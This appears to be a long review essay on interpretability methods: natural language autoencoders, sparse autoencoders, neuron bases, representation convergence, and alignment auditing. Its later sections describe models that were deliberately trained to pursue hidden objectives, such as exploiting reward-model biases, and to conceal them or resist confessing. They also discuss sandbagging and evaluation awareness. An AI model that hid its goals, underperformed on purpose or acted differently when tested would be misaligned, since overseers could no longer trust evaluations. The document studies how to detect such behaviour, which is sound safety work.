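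This is a useful warning about the labels models give their own concepts. A person who read "lack" without trying it out would have misunderstood it. The method still depends on the researchers' choices, because they selected the short answers that gave the new word its meaning.

One objection to new words is that people can describe any concept with a long enough combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. Othello-GPT gives this objection some support. Nanda compares studying it to studying an alien's brain, yet researchers made sense of it with the words "mine" and "yours". The difficulty was choosing among familiar concepts. Nobody yet knows whether familiar concepts would be enough for the orbit model.

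### Letting the model write the description

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that does not require anyone to name a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two altered copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbaliser receives the model's internal activity at one token, h, and writes a description of it in English.
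2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces its own estimate of the activity, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

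The method can find things researchers would not have thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. A probe could also have detected "Russian", but only if someone had thought to train it to.

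They contrast a verbaliser, which is given no question, with models that answer researchers' questions about internal activity. Such a model can guess from cues in the question, and simple changes of wording moved its scores by as much as 10 per cent.

Human assumptions still enter through the training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained it on summaries of ordinary texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after the researchers asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser's descriptions therefore begin as one language model's guesses about another, and a penalty during the rest of training keeps its writing from drifting too far from that starting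 style.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

The reconstruction score measures how well the activity can be restored from its description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this doesn't test those guesses, because a description can contain enough information to identify the activity while being wrong about what the activity does. In their example, a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to identify the activity, the claim about softening bad news could be true, false or missing without changing the score.

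Suppose someone built a reconstructor for Othello-GPT that took English descriptions as input. "The disc is black and Black is about to move" would identify the same state as "the disc belongs to the player about to move and Black is about to move". Both descriptions could score perfectly, although the network stores the disc's owner and not its colour. A researcher who trusted the score could again conclude that the network stores colour.

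Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim about the input text generally harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones, which is what Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness. The descriptions also contained invented details at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that does not appear in it. The researchers therefore advise looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

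Anyone can read the text to check a claim about it, but claims about the model's processing are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. A description of dogs, for example, is unlikely to explain how a model processes a recipe, but nobody can rule it out.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on questions with known answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, infer facts such as an essay writer's native language or the period a book dates from. The model was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own internal activity than when given the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained real information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

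Their results also support Šekrst and Geld. After the first part of training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. A description that helps to reconstruct the activity doesn't always tell investigators what they want to know. Bazzani and Mossing got more accurate descriptions by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they rewarded true claims throughout training.

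They also cite other researchers' finding that descriptions of this kind, and several other ways of reading internal activity, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A description may therefore be informative about what a model has read but of little use for predicting what it would have done with a different prompt.

### What an intervention can refute

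One reply is that researchers can test a label or description by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the model behaves as their interpretation predicts. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier Anthropic research, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that they took to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Their interpretation could have failed this test, because the answer should not have changed in that way if the original activity had stood for something unrelated to the state.

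This is a good reply to the charge that interpretability researchers can only find their own concepts in a model. But the concept of "Texas" came from a second model that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts, and explaining a single question took a lot of work. Šekrst and Geld call such tests the best available standard but doubt that people can apply them at the scale at which companies use these models.

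A failed intervention can also mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They edited the descriptions to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the new line ended as they predicted. Replacing the model's activity with the edited version had no effect. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. Someone who had tried only the replacement in Opus might have rejected a sound interpretation because the edit was in the wrong place.

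In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activity, from its content, the thing in the world that it represents. A successful intervention shows that the vehicle affects behaviour, but it does not settle the content, because several contents may predict the same effect. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activity, which made odd answers much more common. They take this as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activity might equally represent the instructions or a disposition towards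 certain answers.

Researchers can narrow the choice by looking for cases where the rival interpretations predict different results, as the fixed vector did for "black" and "mine". The same approach could help with evaluation awareness, a model's apparent recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often during real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activity representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. In a small sign of this confusion, the measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing tests for AI.

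A better comparison would use messages from real students who paste old exam questions into a chatbot while revising. These messages look like a benchmark, but nobody is testing the model. If the descriptions mentioned testing as often for these messages as for an actual benchmark, researchers would have reason to think they had found the format of an exam and labeled it as testing because testing was their own concern.

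## Whether a network has natural units or only the ones researchers choose

Researchers can search a network without naming a concept in advance, but they still have to assume what kinds of parts the network has. They might examine single neurons, patterns of activity spread over many neurons, or circuits, which are groups of connected components that produce some behaviour. If one of these divisions is natural, meaning it matches how the network computes, different researchers should find the same parts. If the parts they find change with their tools, those parts may reflect the researchers' choices as much as the network itself.

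### Overlapping concepts

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, though the obvious candidate, is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation was superposition. On this view a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way:

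cat = (1, 0)

car = (−1/2, √3/2)

ship = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These directions point 120 degrees apart. Multiplying the activity by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. If only "cat" is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for cat and −1/2 for each of the others, so a network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the network can't recover any of them. The scheme works only when few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for text because most sentences mention neither cats nor ships.

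### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It turns the activity h into a list of strengths f, one for each feature in a large dictionary, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training lowers

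‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the autoencoder could set every strength to zero. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths, so training favours descriptions that use few features. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much error they will accept for a shorter description. If one feature with a true strength of 1 explains all the activity, the total is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. A newer version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

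This objective favors short descriptions whether or not the network uses the same ones. Suppose two concepts always occur together at strength 1, along perpendicular directions u and v. Listing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (u + v)/√2 and strength √2 reconstructs exactly the same activity with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training merges them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together unless researchers add further assumptions.

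The method also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes or when other directions are added to it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activity at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model well for one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so they don't show how often ordinary activity behaves this way. But because such vectors exist, researchers can't rely on this assumption for a new direction without testing it.

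### The same activity, different features

If an autoencoder uncovers features that were already in the network, a second autoencoder should uncover them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

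Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. By this definition, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

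The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to think the legal feature was missing.

The share of features that two autoencoders have in common also depends on their design and training. It was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with the older penalty than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries and the older design had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.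 Their result means that no single dictionary can support a claim that a model lacks some concept. It does not prove that the network has no natural features, because training can settle on many different solutions and may miss the right one.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for features in networks that should have no meaningful ones. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained autoencoders on both the real and the randomised models.

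Heap and colleagues scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. The model is then given passages with certain tokens marked and judges from the description whether the marks are in the right places. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions did worse in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a word was never represented the same way twice, and the scores fell close to chance.

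The sparse structure that an autoencoder finds in a network may come from the text. Suppose the input is h = Dz, where z lists a few active concepts and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. A layer with random weights R then produces Rh = (RD)z. This is still a sum of a few directions, so an autoencoder can find them even though the layer has learned nothing.

The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the randomised models they mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, but in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing interesting in trained models, and mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their result counts against using a high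 average score as evidence that a feature is part of what a network learned.

### Many circuits for one small network

Features describe activity at one place in a network. To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the components work together, and for this they usually look for a circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for circuits single out one explanation. They used a network small enough to search thoroughly, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It had learned the rule "exactly one of the two facts holds", which the spam filter's rule B also uses. There are several ways to compute this rule:

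| Mentions money | Unknown sender | At least one | Both | Only money | Only unknown sender | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could work out "at least one" and "both", then answer yes when the first is true and the second is not. It could instead work out "only money" and "only unknown sender", and answer yes when either is true. Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

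Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then listed the ways each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps consistent with their activity, which gave an average of 535.8 explanations per circuit and more than 45,000 in all. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activity and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both procedures.

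Some of these disagreements are minor. Two circuits may differ only in whether they include a neuron that has no effect, and a network may really do the same job in two places. But when two different procedures pass the same intervention test, anyone who relies on interventions to show what a network computes has a serious problem.

The problem was worse in bigger networks. As each layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when a network had to learn several rules at once, up to four, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to do many things with the same neurons. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

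They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving components out. They also point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Their count covers only explanations built from logical steps, and describing a network as a circuit is itself a choice. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers in the 1990s described networks that read one item at a time as machines moving between a fixed set of states.

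### The return to neurons

Neurons have an advantage over an autoencoder's features, because nobody has to train a second network to find them. They are also the axes along which a layer applies its rule for changing numbers, and applying the same rule along other axes can give a different result. Suppose a layer receives the pair (1, −1) and replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead.

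The architecture applies a rule to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units of the network's computation in a way that the features in a dictionary are not. But engineers chose that architecture, so even the best candidate for a natural unit depends on the assumptions built around the model.

Earlier researchers had often compared features with neurons' activity after the next set of weights had mixed it together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured it before the mixing. They had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the answer, kept the most influential ones and fixed the rest at their average activity. If m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for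 the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and with a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results. That is as compact as the circuits built from autoencoder features. The belief that neuron circuits must be unmanageably large had therefore come partly from where and how researchers measured. A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands, though, and the test used only four simple sentence patterns.

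Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata says that no later neuron does. Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret. If so, much of the apparent mixing of unrelated things in the same neurons came from the architecture and not from a general need to store them together.

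For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The audits and the earlier project used different models and standards, so the increase does not measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

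Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" later in training, and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The connection is clear from the neuron's development, but someone who saw only the final list of inputs might call them unrelated. This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, since a researcher who is free to choose the description can group very different things under one heading. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

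A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on what people regard as one concept. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the alternatives were random texts, which are easy to rule out because most have nothing to do with the neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on stranger material, such as gibberish and prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, because people most need to understand those cases.

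The finding that few neurons matter at once also looks different across models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, a person could not read them all to explain one token.

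*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic contributed in November, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. It does so because a neuron can respond to many things, but whenever it is active it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the sum that the layers pass along. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely.

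In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's contribution meant roughly the same thing in most layers. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but these were generally related to it. These findings undermine the earlier assumption that a neuron with varied inputs must have no single role. The researchers still influenced the result, because they chose to define a neuron's role by its output. Whether "John" is one concept or a word shared by two also still depends on people's categories.

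Individual neurons may be the natural units in some parts of a network, and overlapping directions in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models store overlapping directions in the running sum between layers, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where the overlap would cause too much noise. If Linsefors is right, a researcher who applies one kind of unit everywhere will get clear results in some places and confusing ones in others.

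### Whether separately trained networks converge

If separately trained networks kept developing the same units, that would be good evidence that researchers find these units rather than impose them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites several older studies in which networks with different starting weights often developed features with similar functions. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text.

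Different networks have different numbers of neurons, so researchers cannot compare them neuron by neuron. Instead, they compare which inputs produce similar activity within each network. For example, they might give 1,000 photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten others that produce the most similar activity in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. Chance would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models converge to.

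Critics dispute how much of the similarity is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) recalculated the scores after shuffling the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance. They found that larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate the scores, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). After correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. The overlap in which items were neighbours still rose, but the distances between neighbours did not match in the same way.

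The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend in overall similarity can disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score across layers, and conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement is still an open question.

Similarity can also come from a shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612 after training and 0.864 in untrained models, out of a maximum of 1. Training made the models less alike by this measure, so a high score is weak evidence that models have discovered the same thing about the world. Anyone who attributes similarity only to architecture would still have to explain the growing agreement about neighbours that Gröger and colleagues found.

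Researchers also have to decide when two networks' representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a loose enough standard makes convergence almost trivial. If two networks each describe 1,000 photographs with 4,096 numbers, weighted sums can usually turn one network's descriptions into the other's exactly, whatever the networks have learned. If researchers instead require every distance between descriptions to match, networks of different sizes and with different objectives generally won't match. Even strong agreement under a sensible standard could arise because people photograph and write about the world in similar ways and supply nearly all the training data.

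In 1992 Dreyfus discussed a much smaller case, NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s and that learned to pronounce English text. It received seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Dreyfus noted that training it from different random starts did not produce consistent features, which fit his view that a network can acquire a skill without a theory of it. If the features had been the theory behind good pronunciation, every network that pronounced well should have had the same ones.

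Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared three networks that had started from different weights. The trained weights were also completely different, but when they grouped pairs of letters and sounds by the activity each pair produced, all three networks separated vowels from consonants and had broadly similar groups within them. Modern evidence of consistency across networks is likewise strongest for relations between items and much weaker for individual features.

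That helps a critic who wants to know whether a kind of model treats two cases as similar, because the answer may hold for other models too. It gives less support to someone who expects a single feature or neuron found in one model to appear in the next. Paulo and Belrose changed only the autoencoder's starting weights and kept the language model the same. The matching test for neurons would be to train the language model twice from different starting weights and check whether, for instance, the *Titanic* neuron that Cammarata describes appears both times. If it appeared only once, it could still be a natural unit of that model, but researchers would have to catalogue neurons again after every training run.

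## What opening a model adds to examining how it was made

Opening models is slow and expensive if researchers have to study a model's parts afresh after every training run. The training choices may be a better place to start because, according to premise 3, people can examine them without reading the model's internals. Interpretability researchers reply that some of the most serious faults are visible only from inside. Researchers can now compare the two approaches by auditing models with deliberately planted faults.

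### The case for examining the choices first

Elkus's essay *All Boxes Are Black* begins with a question from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who asked whether the law should forbid an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain how it works, if a human surgeon cures 80 per cent. Elkus likes the reply that medicine is already full of black boxes, since people take pills because they will probably work. Following the engineer and philosopher Ranulph Glanville, Elkus uses "black box" to mean the boundary between an observer and what the observer does not know, so opening the box moves the boundary only for one person and only for a while. People still decide what information goes into machines and where to use them, and Elkus thinks they can understand the consequences of those decisions without opening the box.

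This is easier to accept for Elkus's example of impersonal machines run by bureaucracies than for the models trained on insecure code, whose broad misbehaviour surprised even the researchers who chose the training examples.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, so treating it as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. The health-cost algorithm supports this view, because researchers found its racial disparity and traced it to the prediction target without interpreting the model.

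Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from a justification for it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes the comparison with a person who, asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, a complete causal account of a refused loan would not show whether the refusal was fair. But a causal account can defeat a justification. If a bank says it refused an applicant over missed payments, but the network responded only to the postcode, the bank's reason was not the real one. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan's paper does not claim to make a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

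Cofone and Strandburg base a legal proposal on the preference for examining how a model was made over opening it. Applicants can game a scoring system only by changing facts about themselves. The designer controls the objective, the training data and the type of model, so disclosing them gives applicants little to exploit. Cofone and Strandburg would also let patterns of error trigger further disclosure. If a lender wrongly refused 5 per cent of the reliable borrowers in one group and 20 per cent in another, it would be presumed to owe further disclosure, but could rebut that presumption by explaining the difference. Applying this rule doesn't require opening the model, but the gap is hard to measure because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

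Some critics think the term "black box" exaggerates how mysterious AI models are. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* grants that it is unclear how the connected neurons work, but argues that a language model's good and bad behavior has a familiar explanation, since "the model responds to text by generating similar text". That is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't specify which of the many texts similar to a prompt the model will produce.

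### What interpretability researchers reply

*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires a functional understanding of a trained system as a whole. It recommends strategies from the life sciences, where researchers work out what a system's parts do and how they fit together. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason to expect success by hypothesizing that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. It also requires these explanations to be falsifiable. That requirement matters as much as the hypothesis because there are doubts about whether features and circuits are natural units.

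Interpretability researchers' best argument for looking inside a model is that it might be deceptive. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, even if its makers neither intended this nor knew about it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that without reliable ways to detect deception, nobody can trust an evaluation to reveal what a model is disposed to do. The team thinks that monitoring a model from outside has structural limits and that methods using its internal representations are more promising.

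A 2025 study, cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), supports the worry about testing from outside. It found that outside access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than they could.

### A readable model of pneumonia

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) describes a case that the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. The neural networks were the most accurate. But the team had also trained a model whose rules people could read, and under one of those rules, patients with asthma would be sent home, even though they are especially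 vulnerable.

The rule described a real pattern in the records. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the extra care worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Some invented figures show what a model learns from such records:

| Patients | Care they received | Complications in the records | Complications with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
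| With asthma | Intensive | 2% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 8% | 8% |

A model trained on the third column correctly predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma, and its predictions stay correct as long as the hospital keeps its policy. If the hospital acts on the predictions and sends these patients home, their risk rises towards 20 per cent.

Reading the model therefore exposed a fault in how the problem was framed. The target measured what happened to patients after treatment, but the doctors needed to know what would happen without treatment. A critic could have found this fault without any model by asking what care the patients in the records had received, though the strange rule gave the doctors a reason to ask.

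Caruana and colleagues also used the readable rules to draw a conclusion about a network they had not read. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This inference relies on how the models were made, since both kinds had learned from the same records. The team could have checked it without opening a network by giving it the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. That test is quick, but only someone who already suspects asthma would run it. A network may also have learned other patterns that nobody suspects and that a short list of rules leaves out.

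Making a model readable can make it less accurate. Nautilus describes how Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company two models. The company chose the less accurate one because its staff could follow the rules. Cofone and Strandburg think the loss of accuracy is often small, and point out that organisations choose how opaque their models are.

Some faults would not appear in any readable stand-in for a model. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design an electronic circuit to tell two tones apart. The software rearranged the components over thousands of rounds. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly, but it needed several components that weren't connected to the rest. Thompson took it apart and found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It failed when he copied the layout onto another batch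 of components or changed the temperature. Testing the circuit in a warmer room would have revealed the failure, but he had to take it apart to explain why it failed. The task alone would not have led a critic to predict the failure or its cause.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how its training worked:

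1. The pretraining text included invented documents about a fake Oxford University study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, reward models being the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The list included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

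Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters most, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

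These two routes may have overlapped. In that work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fake study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way of searching the training data. They judge that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

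They then ran their own version with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, giving it different combinations of tools. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, so a list of odd habits was not enough.

One tool, their verbaliser, turns internal activity into English descriptions. They trained it without the documents about the fake study. Auditors that could only talk to the model and read these descriptions still found the cause in some runs. Typically, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description that called this a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

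This is good evidence that reading a model can sometimes replace access to its training data. The method requires the model's weights, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model and so contained what that model had learned about the study. The results also depend on which layer researchers read, since verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

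Auditors given only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the verbaliser's descriptions didn't help them further. Auditors given the data from every stage of training did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

In the game, the fault was easier to find by searching the data because the documents stated it plainly. The insecure coding examples contained no such statement.

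### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Researchers cannot learn from a single model which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways. Some versions learned from documents that described the behaviour and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Within each group, some versions received weaker training against confessing and others received stronger training.

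The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
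| Openings that the model had to continue in its answers | 51.6% |
| A change to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods gave the auditor a varied set of prompts written by a second language model, and none used the audited model's internals. Tools that did use the internals helped with the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

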